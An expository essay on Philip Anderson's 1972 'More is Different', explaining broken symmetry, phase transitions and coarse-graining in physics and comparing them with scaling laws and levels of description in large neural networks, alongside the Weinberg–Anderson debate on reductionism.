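# Anderson's "More is Different" and levels of description in large neural networks

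## Networks, scale and levels of description

In his 1972 essay "More is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that knowing the laws of the parts is not enough to work out how a large whole will behave. People who build or study artificial neural networks have since adopted the phrase, because these networks also consist of very many simple parts and their behaviour changes as they grow. Judging whether the comparison holds requires some vocabulary from both machine learning and the physics of large systems.

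### Networks and training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Its units, or neurons, sit in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the units in the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number (the weight of that connection), adds the results together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer. With $\mathbf{a}^{(\ell)}$ for the list of activations in layer $\ell$, the whole rule is

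$$\mathbf{a}^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W^{(\ell)}\mathbf{a}^{(\ell-1)} + \mathbf{b}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $\mathbf{b}$ the biases, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, draws a small example with three inputs, one hidden layer of four units and two outputs. It has 26 adjustable numbers, or parameters. (People often say "weights" when they mean all the parameters, biases included.) Modern systems regularly have hundreds of billions, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

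Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, averaged over many examples. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight $w$, a computer works out how the loss $L$ would change if that weight alone moved slightly, and then shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

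$$w \rightarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. All the weights move together, and the procedure repeats many times.

A language model is a network that does this for text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary, typically of around 100,000 tokens, comes next. In Hohm's example the input is "The capital of Germany is", and the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

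### Scale

"Scale" covers three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data (trillions of tokens for large models) and the compute, meaning the total amount of calculation that goes into training. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models falls along a power law in each of them. Such an empirical power law is a scaling law. For the number of parameters $N$, when neither data nor compute runs short, it reads

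$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Simon and colleagues say these laws describe the test loss, which is the loss on text the model did not see in training, whereas Hohm applies the formula to the training loss. The exponent is small, so the loss falls steadily but slowly as the network grows. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, a tenfold increase lowers it by about 16 per cent, and halving the loss would take a network roughly 9,000 times as large.

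### One network, several descriptions

A level of description is a choice of variables in which to describe a system, and a trained network allows several.

The individual weights are the lowest level of description. A complete list of them, together with the rule for combining them, determines everything the network computes. Researchers can read this list, and engineers wrote the equations that govern the network, whereas physicists and biologists mostly have to infer governing equations from observations. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since anyone with access to the training run can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. They see complexity as the obstacle, because a theory that follows each of hundreds of billions of interacting numbers seems to them all but hopeless.

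One can also describe the same network by what its activations encode. A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something about the input. If a combination of activations in a language model is large whenever the text is in French and close to zero otherwise, that combination is a feature. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as the connections through which the French feature raises the probability of French words. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain trained networks in these terms. Features are not labelled in the weights, so most of the work is finding them.

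The coarsest descriptions use totals and averages, such as the loss. Simon and colleagues observe that the quantities in deep learning that follow laws most closely tend to be aggregates over many weights and samples. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they hope for a mathematical theory of training, which they compare to physics.

A network's list of weights determines its loss on a given set of test examples, but different lists can give the same loss. For example, swapping two of the four hidden units in Hohm's small network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. The four units can be ordered in 24 ways, so at least 24 lists give the same function and the same loss. A change that leaves a system's governing equations unchanged is called a symmetry, and the physics starts from this idea.

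### The mean-field magnet

The Curie–Weiss model, or mean-field magnet, treats a magnet as $N$ atoms, each of which acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, that points either up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). Every spin interacts equally with every other, and the energy is lower when spins point the same way. Heat disrupts this alignment by flipping spins at random. The magnetization $m$ is the average of the spins, so it is $+1$ if all point up, $-1$ if all point down, and 0 if half point each way. Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so the model has an up-down symmetry.

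What magnetization will the magnet have at temperature $T$? Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, follows the reasoning of Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss. Pick one spin and replace the influence of all the others by their average. In convenient units that influence has strength $m/T$, and a single spin under it has an average value of $\tanh(m/T)$, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from $-1$ to $+1$ and passes through zero with slope 1. But the chosen spin is no different from the rest, so its average must itself equal $m$:

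$$m = \tanh(m/T)$$

One way to solve this is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side, and feed the result back in. At $T = 1.5$, a guess of 0.5 gives 0.32, then 0.21, then 0.14, and continues toward zero. Every other starting guess also leads to zero, so the only solution is $m = 0$. At $T = 0.5$, even a small guess grows. Starting from 0.1 gives 0.20, then 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, and settles at about 0.96. Starting from $-0.1$ leads to $-0.96$. Zero still satisfies the equation, but it is unstable because any small deviation from it grows.

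The change comes at $T = 1$, the critical temperature. Above it the magnet is as symmetric as its equations, and flipping all the spins leaves the magnetization at zero. Below it the magnet sits in one of two states that lack the equations' up-down symmetry, which is called broken symmetry. The temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that an experimenter varies to cause the change. The magnetization is the order parameter, which is zero in the symmetric state and non-zero once the symmetry is broken. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, credits this way of organizing the subject to Lev Landau's work of 1937, and points out that the direction of an order parameter shows how the symmetry is broken and its size shows by how much.

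The order parameter does not jump at $T = 1$. It leaves zero continuously but very steeply, and one per cent below the critical temperature it has already reached about 0.17. The graph of $m$ against $T$ therefore has a sharp corner at exactly one temperature. Such a mathematically sharp change of state is a phase transition. (In other transitions, such as boiling, the order parameter does jump.)

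### Why size matters

No finite magnet has that sharp corner. Kadanoff explains that everything about a magnet in thermal equilibrium follows from a sum with one exponential term for each arrangement of its spins. With finitely many spins, the sum has finitely many terms, each varying smoothly with temperature, so the sum is smooth too. Only an infinite sum can have a corner, so a phase transition in the strict sense occurs only in the large-system limit, the idealization in which the number of parts goes to infinity, written $N \rightarrow \infty$. Applied naively to a handful of spins, the equation $m = \tanh(m/T)$ would predict a transition there as well, which Kadanoff counts as a serious failure of the method.

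What a small magnet does instead is flip. Suppose it is at $T = 0.5$ with $m$ near $+0.96$. Spins turn over one at a time, so to reach $-0.96$ the magnetization has to pass through zero. How often does that happen? Hohm works out the probability of each value of $m$ by weighing two things: how many arrangements of the spins have that magnetization (far more near zero) and how strongly their energy favours them (more when the spins agree). For large $N$ the probability is proportional to

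$$\exp\left(N\left[s(m) + \frac{m^2}{2T}\right]\right)$$

where $s(m)$ is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, divided by $N$. At $T = 0.5$ the bracket comes to 0.69 at $m = 0$ and to 1.02 at $m = \pm 0.96$. The gap of 0.33 looks harmless, but $N$ multiplies it inside an exponential. Balanced arrangements are rarer than magnetized ones by a factor of about $e^{0.33N}$, and a magnet has to wait correspondingly long before it wanders through one of them.

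Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, proved the corresponding result for a magnet in which one randomly chosen spin updates at each step. Below the critical temperature, the time to travel between the two magnetized states grows exponentially with the number of spins, $N$. At $T = 0.5$ their formula gives a waiting time of the order of $e^{0.33N}$ sweeps, where one sweep is $N$ updates. That is a few dozen sweeps for ten spins, about $10^{14}$ for a hundred, and about $10^{142}$ for a thousand. A magnet that had made a trillion sweeps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{30}$ sweeps.

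A magnet of ten spins keeps switching between positive and negative magnetization, so over a long run its magnetization averages to zero, as the symmetry of the equations requires. A magnet of a thousand spins stays on the side where it started, because changing sign would take practically forever. Its individual spins still flip, and at any moment about 2 per cent of them point against the majority. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (Levin, Luczak and Peres, 2007) showed that a magnet of $N$ spins, if confined to one sign of magnetization, reaches equilibrium within that half in on the order of $N \log N$ steps, far fewer than a change of sign takes.

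The corner in the graph also sharpens with size, though less dramatically. Ding and colleagues found that the in-between behaviour around the critical temperature occupies a window whose width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a hundred spins that is about a tenth of the critical temperature, and for $10^{24}$ spins about one part in $10^{12}$. Hohm gives the everyday example of a bucket of water, which holds about $10^{25}$ molecules. Because that number is finite, the water's properties strictly vary smoothly as it cools through 0°C, but the change is so steep that for all practical purposes it is a discontinuity. Studying the infinite system is a way of locating it.

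### Coarse-graining and effective theories

The magnet had $N$ spins and $2^N$ possible arrangements, yet an equation in the single variable $m$ was enough to find its settled states. Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables with fewer summary variables. An effective theory is a set of laws in the summary variables that predicts well without the finer details.

Fluids are a familiar example. A glass of water contains far too many molecules to follow individually, so engineers mentally divide the water into regions that are small to the eye but still hold enormous numbers of molecules, and keep only the average density, velocity and pressure of each region. The equations of fluid flow relate these averages to one another. Molecular details affect these equations only through a few measured constants, such as viscosity, which is the fluid's resistance to flowing.

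Sometimes an even coarser description will do. Simon and colleagues mention the Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow will be smooth or turbulent. For flow through a pipe, it is speed times diameter times density, divided by viscosity. Water moving at one metre per second through a two-centimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of about 20,000, which is well into the turbulent range. A liquid of the same density and ten thousand times the viscosity would have a Reynolds number of about 2 and flow smoothly. One line of arithmetic is enough to predict that the water will be turbulent, even though calculating its path is extremely hard.

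In simple models one can carry out the coarse-graining exactly. Hohm does so for spins in a row, each of which interacts only with its two neighbours, with a strength $K$ (the coupling divided by the temperature). Add up the probabilities over both values of every second spin, so that those spins drop out of the description. The remaining spins again form a row with interactions between neighbours, except that the strength is now

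$$K' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh(2K)$$

and every average that involves only the remaining spins comes out exactly as before. Starting from $K = 1$, repeated rounds give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11, on the way to zero. Seen from far enough away the spins are independent of one another, and this is why a row of spins, unlike the mean-field magnet, has no phase transition at any temperature above absolute zero.

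The loss of a neural network is also a coarse-grained variable, an average over many examples, and a scaling law predicts it from the number of parameters without reference to any particular weight. The equation for the magnet was derived from the spins, whereas Kaplan and colleagues got the scaling law's exponent, 0.076, by fitting a line to measurements. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can reliably predict such exponents for realistic networks.

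## Anderson's 1972 argument, step by step

A scaling law that researchers can fit but not derive is one case of the gap between parts and whole that Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, described over four pages of the journal *Science*. He worked on the theory of solids at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey and held a visiting professorship at Cambridge. The essay expands a lecture that he gave in 1967 at the University of California's campus in La Jolla. (Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025), in *Philip Warren Anderson*, a memoir by three physicists who worked with him as graduate students, date the lecture to 1969, but Anderson himself gave 1967 both in the essay and in a later column.)

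### Intensive and extensive research

The essay opposes a ranking of the sciences. The nuclear physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" research, which uses known laws to explain phenomena. He classed high-energy physics and much of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive. In the passage Anderson quotes, Weisskopf treats both kinds as basic research and concedes that the line between them can blur. But Anderson had recently heard a leading materials scientist quote the passage at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The speaker urged the participants to accept that there were few or no such problems and that only extensive work remained, which he seemed to equate with designing devices.

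The reasoning behind that advice starts from the reductionist hypothesis, that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, and concludes that only the people working on those laws are studying anything fundamental. Anderson fully accepts the hypothesis. He thinks human minds and bodies run on the same laws as all other matter, and that physicists know those laws pretty well outside certain extreme conditions. But he rejects the conclusion because it needs a second premise that nobody has argued for, that a scientist who had the laws could work out everything else from them. He calls this the constructionist hypothesis.

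### Reducing and constructing

Constructing a phenomenon from basic laws is much harder than reducing it to them, because someone who reduces a phenomenon already knows what to explain. A physicist who knows that magnets exist can define the magnetization, look for a mechanism, and check that interacting spins produce it. A physicist who starts with only the rule for the spins must first think of calculating their average. Anderson attributes the failure of construction to "the twin difficulties of scale and complexity". He writes that the behaviour of a large aggregate of particles is not a simple extrapolation from the properties of a few, and that new properties appear at each level of complexity.

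He arranges the sciences in pairs, such that the elementary entities of science X obey the laws of science Y:

| Science X | Science Y |
|---|---|
| Solid-state or many-body physics | Elementary particle physics |
| Chemistry | Many-body physics |
| Molecular biology | Chemistry |
| Cell biology | Molecular biology |
| Psychology | Physiology |
| Social sciences | Psychology |

The chain has a gap, since physiology never appears on the left, but Anderson says only that the order is roughly linear. He argues that X is never "just applied Y", because each stage needs new laws and concepts, and finding them takes as much inspiration and creativity as the stage below did.

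Anderson's "new laws" are regularities in how large collections behave while their parts still obey the old laws. He makes clear that he does not mean the fundamental laws change at large scales, as when physicists use general relativity for the cosmos and quantum mechanics for atoms. Nearly all his examples involve ordinary matter, which obeys the same electrodynamics and quantum theory at every size.

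So far, Anderson has only asserted this. To support it, he turns to his own field, which he thinks is close enough to its underlying laws for physicists to see in detail how a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. The theory of broken symmetry describes this change, and he develops it through a series of increasingly large systems.

### From ammonia to sugar

An ammonia molecule has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, which chemists draw as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens are positively charged, so the molecule has an electric dipole moment, a separation of charge along a particular direction. This puzzled Anderson as a graduate student. He was using ammonia in his own work while a professor was proving to him that no nucleus has a dipole moment. The proof was based on the symmetry of space and time, so it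 should have applied to molecules too.

The professor's theorem turned out to apply only to stationary states, meaning states that do not change in time, and the pyramid is not one of them. The nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens and come out on the other side by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Write $|{\uparrow}\rangle$ for the pyramid with nitrogen on top and $|{\downarrow}\rangle$ for the inverted one. In a simple two-state description the stationary states are the equal mixtures

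$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|{\uparrow}\rangle + |{\downarrow}\rangle\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|{\uparrow}\rangle - |{\downarrow}\rangle\big)$$

Neither has a dipole moment, because the contributions of the two pyramids cancel. Their energies differ by a small amount $\Delta E$. If a molecule starts out as $|{\uparrow}\rangle$ with dipole moment $d$, its average dipole moment at a later time $t$ is

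$$d\cos(2\pi\nu t), \qquad \nu = \Delta E/h$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the energy difference for ammonia as 0.8 in the units that spectroscopists use, inverse centimetres. Multiplying by the speed of light turns this into a frequency of about $2.4 \times 10^{10}$ cycles per second, in line with Anderson's rounded $3 \times 10^{10}$. The pyramid has turned completely inside out after some 20 trillionths of a second.

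Anderson states, without proof, the general rule that a stationary state must have the same symmetry as the laws that govern it. A quantum system can always get from one state to another unless symmetry forbids it, so an unsymmetrical state changes into its mirror images, and only a symmetrical combination of them all remains unchanged. Experimenters can observe that ammonia, a small system, obeys this rule.

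He then moves to heavier molecules of the same shape. Phosphine, PH₃, has phosphorus in place of nitrogen and is twice as heavy as ammonia. Anderson says it inverts at one-tenth of ammonia's rate, which is far too fast. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, report that spectroscopists had tried for more than 80 years to detect the inversion without success. They calculate that the energy difference in the lowest state is at most about $10^{-10}$ inverse centimetres, or three cycles per second. McKenzie cites another estimate of $10^{-8}$, or about 300 cycles per second. Phosphine therefore inverts between a hundred million and ten billion times more slowly than ammonia. The main cause is its higher barrier, about 1.5 electronvolts against ammonia's 0.22, since the tunnelling rate falls roughly exponentially with the barrier's height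 and width.

The correction helps Anderson's case, because behaviour changes far more abruptly from one molecule to the next than he supposed. Physicists already treat phosphine as having one fixed shape. Sousa-Silva and colleagues, for example, had earlier computed 16 billion transitions in its spectrum by assuming that the barrier is infinitely high, so that the molecule never inverts. This assumption works well only for the lower energy levels. When the molecule vibrates strongly in the bending motion that leads toward inversion, they predict an energy difference more than a hundred million times larger than in the lowest state, large enough for modern instruments to detect.

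In phosphorus trifluoride, PF₃, much heavier fluorine atoms replace the hydrogens. Anderson reports that nobody has seen it invert at a measurable rate, although theory still guarantees that it eventually would. For sugar, with about 40 atoms, he thinks it no longer makes sense to expect inversion. The sugar molecules made by living organisms all spiral in the same direction, and they never invert, either by tunnelling or by thermal motion at normal temperatures. A chemist has to disregard both inversion and the left-right symmetry of the underlying laws. Anderson writes that the symmetry laws "have been, not repealed, but broken".

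Sugar also shows the limits of this kind of symmetry breaking. When chemists synthesize it from simpler ingredients close to thermal equilibrium, they get equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules on average, so the population is mirror-symmetric even though each molecule is not. Anderson notes that only living things produced a population in which one hand prevails.

The series illustrates Anderson's title imperfectly. Ammonia, phosphine and phosphorus trifluoride all have four atoms, so "more" means heavier atoms and higher barriers, and the number of parts increases only with sugar. Four atoms can be enough for a lasting left- or right-handed form. McKenzie cites calculations for hydrogen disulfide and its heavier relatives, also four-atom molecules, that put their energy differences below $10^{-6}$ inverse centimetres. He also considers the molecule's surroundings, which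 Anderson leaves out. Even ammonia has a definite shape in most situations, because contact with its environment in a warm or dense gas destroys the mixture of the two pyramids, a process called decoherence. The smaller the energy difference, the weaker the disturbance needed to destroy the mixture. The number of parts plays a clearer role in solids.

### Crystals and rigidity

Many crystals have a net dipole moment in each unit cell, the small block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal. In some, called ferroelectrics, an electric field can reverse this moment. The crystal acquires the moment spontaneously as it settles into its lowest energy. By symmetry, a state with the opposite moment has exactly the same energy, but Anderson says the system is so large that neither heat nor quantum mechanics could convert one state into the other within the age of the universe. A single piece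 of inanimate matter therefore has a net asymmetry, unlike a flask of synthesized sugar. The mean-field magnet behaves the same way, and the time it takes to reverse grows exponentially with the number of spins.

The regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal is a broken symmetry, although crystals look like the most symmetrical objects there are. The laws governing the atoms are the same at every point in space, but the atoms occupy particular places, and their pattern matches itself only when shifted by a whole number of lattice spacings. The crystal's conspicuous new symmetry is therefore smaller than the one it lost. Anderson generalizes that a really big system need not have the symmetry of the laws that govern it, and usually has less.

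The lost symmetry affects how the material behaves. The atoms of a crystal lower their energy by keeping fixed positions relative to one another, so a push on one end of a steel bar moves the other end too. Anderson calls this "rigidity", meaning that the body can respond to external forces only as a whole. Sound waves and superconductivity have the same origin. Rigidity seems ordinary to us because it is familiar. Anderson suggests that an intelligent being made of gas, living on Jupiter, might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than a superfluid. None of this violates the symmetry of space and time, because the laws are still the same at every position and the crystal could have formed a little to the left.

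### The nucleus and the two impossible things

The atomic nucleus, with at most about 300 protons and neutrons, falls between molecules and solids. Anderson recalls that until the early 1950s, nuclear physicists thought of it as a featureless round ball. Then they realized that it can be shaped like a football or a plate; for this he cites a 1953 paper by Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson. The evidence came from nuclear reactions and from the energies a nucleus can have. A perfectly round quantum object has no rotational energy levels, because turning it changes nothing. A football-shaped one can rotate end over end, and in the simplest case the energies of its first three levels above the lowest state are in the ratio 6 : 20 : 42, given by $J(J+1)$ with $J = 2, 4, 6$. A physicist who measures levels spaced roughly like this can infer that the nucleus is elongated.

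Strictly speaking, though, a nucleus has no such shape. Three, four or ten particles whirling around each other do not define a rotating football, and Anderson holds that the notion becomes rigorous only in the large-system limit, $N \rightarrow \infty$. Physicists work out the spectrum that a large body of that shape would have, see an imperfect version of it in the nucleus, and conclude that the nucleus is approaching large-scale behaviour without having reached it. Deriving this behaviour from the fundamental laws with a computer, he writes, would take "two impossible things": solving the problem for infinitely many particles, and then applying the result to a finite nucleus. The second step is a problem because the result holds exactly only for the infinite body, and someone has to judge that a couple of hundred particles are close enough.

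A nucleus has finitely many particles, and its energy levels follow from their equations, so a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle calculate the spectrum without taking any limit. Anderson's claim is too strong if it means that no computer could ever do this. But the computer would produce only a list of numbers, and recognizing a football-shaped nucleus in them requires a concept that comes from large bodies. His argument is therefore stronger as a claim about where concepts come from than about what computers can calculate.

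The same distinction applies to Anderson's challenge to his readers to predict the inversion of ammonia from quantum mechanics without ever using the unsymmetrical pyramid. Chemists have made some progress since. McKenzie reports that for small molecules they can now treat nuclei and electrons on an equal footing and find molecular structure in the solutions, without first assuming fixed nuclear positions. He still considers molecular structure a new property of the whole and a useful basis for effective theories.

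### Superconductivity

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, when he cooled mercury to 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, and John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it in 1957, as Chandra and colleagues recount. By Anderson's count, physicists had every fundamental law they needed 30 years before they had the explanation, which means they had those laws by the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics was new.

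He attributes the delay to a broken symmetry that is extremely hard to visualize. In a superconductor, the electrons pair up and share a single quantum wave, which has an amplitude and a phase, the wave's position in its cycle. The equations do not favour any particular phase, just as the magnet's equations do not favour up or down, but the superconductor settles on one. This is hard to picture because nothing in everyday life resembles a phase the way a compass needle resembles a magnetization.

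The 30 years are suggestive but not decisive evidence against construction. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer eventually explained superconductivity in terms of electrons and the vibrations of the crystal lattice, so constructing it from lower-level laws was possible. But they did so 46 years after an experiment had revealed the phenomenon. The case supports the view that knowing the laws is not enough to lead people to a phenomenon, but it leaves open whether a cleverer physicist in 1930 who had never heard of superconductors could have predicted them.

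The discovery of the Josephson effect shows the benefit of working in the other direction. Brian Josephson, a graduate student who attended Anderson's lectures in Cambridge in 1961–62, considered two superconductors separated by a very thin insulating layer. He predicted that if their phases differ by $\delta$, a current proportional to $\sin\delta$ should flow between them with no voltage applied. Chandra and colleagues relate that Bardeen at first opposed the prediction, even though it drew on his own theory, because many physicists believed that the phase of a quantum wave could have no physical consequences. John Rowell, working with Anderson at Bell Laboratories, saw a convincing Josephson current in January 1963.

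### The limits that Anderson set

"More is Different" is known for its attack on constructionism, but it also defends analyzing systems into their parts. Anderson calls the relationship between a system and its parts an intellectual "one-way street", on which synthesis is all but impossible while analysis can be fruitful in all kinds of ways. He thinks Josephson would probably not have found his effect without an understanding of the broken symmetry in superconductors. Biology likewise took on a new aspect once researchers reduced genetics to biochemistry. Anderson therefore disagrees with the physicist Brian Pippard, who had advised scientists to cultivate their own valleys and not build roads over the mountains between the sciences. He favors such roads, though he says nobody can see them from the viewpoint of one science alone.

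Anderson is harshest on molecular biologists who try to reduce everything about human beings, from the common cold to the religious instinct, to "only" chemistry. He expects more levels of organization between DNA and human behaviour than between quantum electrodynamics and DNA, and each may need its own concepts.

Anderson offers some guesses about how far broken symmetry extends up the hierarchy of sciences. DNA is regular enough for a cell to read it along its length, but its units vary from place to place, so it carries information as a line of type does. Living things also show regularity in time, in rhythms that help them draw energy from their surroundings and handle information. Beyond that he imagines specialization of function, and admits that he is piling "speculation on speculation". At some point, he says, one has to stop talking about decreasing symmetry and call it increasing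 complication. He also concedes that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in the simple cases of many-body physics and how it arises in truly complex biological and cultural ones. This caveat matters for the later use of his title for neural networks, because he claims the mechanism, with its order and sharp transitions, only for inert matter, and claims just the asymmetry between analysis and synthesis for everything above that.

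The essay ends with an exchange attributed to F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway. Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from other people, and Hemingway replies that they have more money. Hemingway means to deflate the remark, but Anderson's title implies that having more of something can itself make a real difference.

Anderson's essay became a standard reference on emergence, although, as Chandra and colleagues point out, it never uses the word. Readers still draw opposite lessons from it about reductionism. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) takes Anderson's acceptance of reductionism at face value, while *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) finds in the essay strong arguments against the reductionism he professes.

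Anderson adopted the vocabulary of emergence later. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, a *Physics Today* column, Anderson (1991) calls the essay an early manifesto for an "infinitely quiet revolution" and describes the new symmetry of a large system as an "emergent property". He was writing for physics departments that had to judge job applicants from unfamiliar fields, and the first example he lists is neural networks. The old ranking of fields had survived, and he quotes two prominent physicists, Marvin Goldberger and Wolfgang Panofsky, who had written in *The New York Times* that branches of physics other than particle physics do not search for fundamental laws as such, because physicists have known these since the 1920s. Anderson replies by asking what broken symmetry is, if it is not fundamental.

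Anderson welcomed the attempt to bring the various ways new properties arise into one science of complexity, but he feared it might turn out like General Systems Theory, which he considered well-meant, premature and intellectually lightweight. He wanted specific, testable mechanisms. Sometimes a mechanism found in one subject would apply in another, but where it did not, he thought researchers should not try to connect the two subjects.

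## What a "new law" can mean, and who disputes it

Anderson leaves open how strongly to read his claim that each level of organization needs new laws. He might mean that the laws are underivable in principle, so that no derivation from the level below exists and even a computer with unlimited time and memory would fail. Or he might mean that they are underivable only in practice, because the derivation is too long to carry out or because nobody would think of it without first seeing the phenomenon. His phrase "twin difficulties of scale and complexity" suggests the practical reading, while "two impossible things" suggests the in-principle one. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) paraphrases him as saying that the properties of complex systems may be "difficult or impossible to deduce", which allows either reading.

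### Weinberg's arrows of explanation

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg gave the best-known reply. In 1987 he and Anderson testified before Congress on opposite sides of a plan to build a particle accelerator at an estimated cost of 4.4 billion dollars. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, Weinberg (1987) concedes that the physics of solids and liquids is as profound as particle physics, and that large systems need new concepts. For example, he doubts that anyone could recognize turbulence or temperature in the mass of output from a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water.

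Weinberg does insist that explanation has a direction. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets before Isaac Newton found the law of gravity, and Newton worked backwards from Kepler's laws to his own. Yet physicists agree that Newton's laws explain Kepler's and not the reverse. Weinberg imagines an arrow for each such explanation and observes that the arrows, followed backwards, seem to converge on the physics of the very small. He regards this as a fact about nature that doesn't imply anything about how scientists should work. In a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, he accepts that a forecaster may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules. But he argues that cold fronts are what they are because of air and water vapour, and that no laws of weather are logically independent of physics.

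The meaning of "in principle" is clearer in some cases than in others. Physicists can calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Nobody calculates the chemistry of DNA that way, but Weinberg points out that a method exists and would work on a big enough computer. For the energy levels of an iron nucleus, physicists in 1987 had no method that would work on a computer of any size. Most of them still believed that the theory of quarks explains nuclei in principle, and Weinberg admits that he is not sure what the phrase means there. He also sets historical accidents aside, whereas *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* emphasizes them and argues that "obey" and "determine" are not synonyms. Its example is amino acids, where, as with Anderson's sugar, the laws do not determine whether the left-handed or right-handed form prevails.

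Anderson (2002) replied in a review of Weinberg's collected essays, *Facing Up*. He says that he agrees with 99 per cent of Weinberg's opinions but thinks science is "more web than tree". Irreversibility, broken symmetry and adaptive evolution connect many sciences and do not necessarily depend on the details of the underlying fields. He therefore rejects Weinberg's view that biology and economics have no freestanding principles.

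Anderson and Weinberg are partly answering different questions. One is why an iron bar loses its magnetism at a particular temperature. The answer lies in iron's electrons, which fits Weinberg's arrows. The other is why magnets, crystals and superconductors all settle into states less symmetric than the laws that govern them. Iron's electrons don't explain this, because the other materials don't contain them.

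### Protection from detail

Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, go further than Anderson. The theory in their title is the quantum-mechanical equation for electrons and atomic nuclei, which they consider sufficient for practically everything in daily life. Physicists can solve it accurately for only about ten particles, because the memory needed grows exponentially with the number of particles. If the quantum wave of one particle takes $M$ numbers to describe, the wave of $k$ particles takes $M^k$. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction of space, one particle needs 1,000 numbers and ten particles need $10^{30}$. Approximations can handle many more particles, but Laughlin and Pines describe them as an art that depends on experiment and is least reliable where experiments are scarce.

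Besides this practical argument, they make one about principle. Simple electrical measurements on superconducting rings give a certain combination of fundamental constants to high accuracy, although a ring contains far too many atoms for an exact calculation. They argue that an approximate calculation cannot predict an exact result, so the exactness must come from a "higher organizing principle", in this case broken symmetry. The principle would still hold if the underlying equation were different. They call a stable state of matter a quantum protectorate if such a principle alone determines its behaviour at low energies. For example, every ordinary crystal carries sound, whatever its atoms are, so the sound reveals little about the atoms.

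They concede that for some protectorates one can at least see a logical path to the microscopic equation. For others, such as the copper-oxide superconductors, they think every trace of the link has disappeared. In his lecture *Mesoscopic Protection*, Laughlin (2000) flatly rejects the claim that effects like superconductivity can be deduced from the microscopic level.

The evidence for insensitivity to detail is strong, but it does not show that deduction is impossible, since a proof can start from only a few facts about the atoms. Some exact results do not need exact calculation either. For example, symmetry alone fixes a finite magnet's long-run magnetization at exactly zero. However, physicists often cannot take the earlier step of showing that a given collection of atoms will become a crystal or a superconductor at all. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*,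 argue that discarding nearly all the information about a system usually ruins prediction, so when prediction still works, that is a highly non-trivial fact about the microscopic theory.

### Does the explanation need infinity?

Physicists took some time to accept that sharp phase transitions occur only in infinite systems, and at a meeting in 1937 Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote. The philosopher Robert Batterman concludes from this that understanding real, finite systems requires idealizing them as infinite. He defends this "manifestly outlandish proposal", as he calls it, in a 2005 paper that *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) quotes.

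His reason is that the limit is singular, meaning that the infinite system, which has a sharp corner, differs in kind from all the finite systems that approach it. Batterman denies that a smooth graph can approximate a corner in any useful sense. According to *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), he accepts that the higher-level theory will probably follow from the lower-level one where the limit is not singular. Where it is singular, he recommends that we stop talking about reduction altogether.

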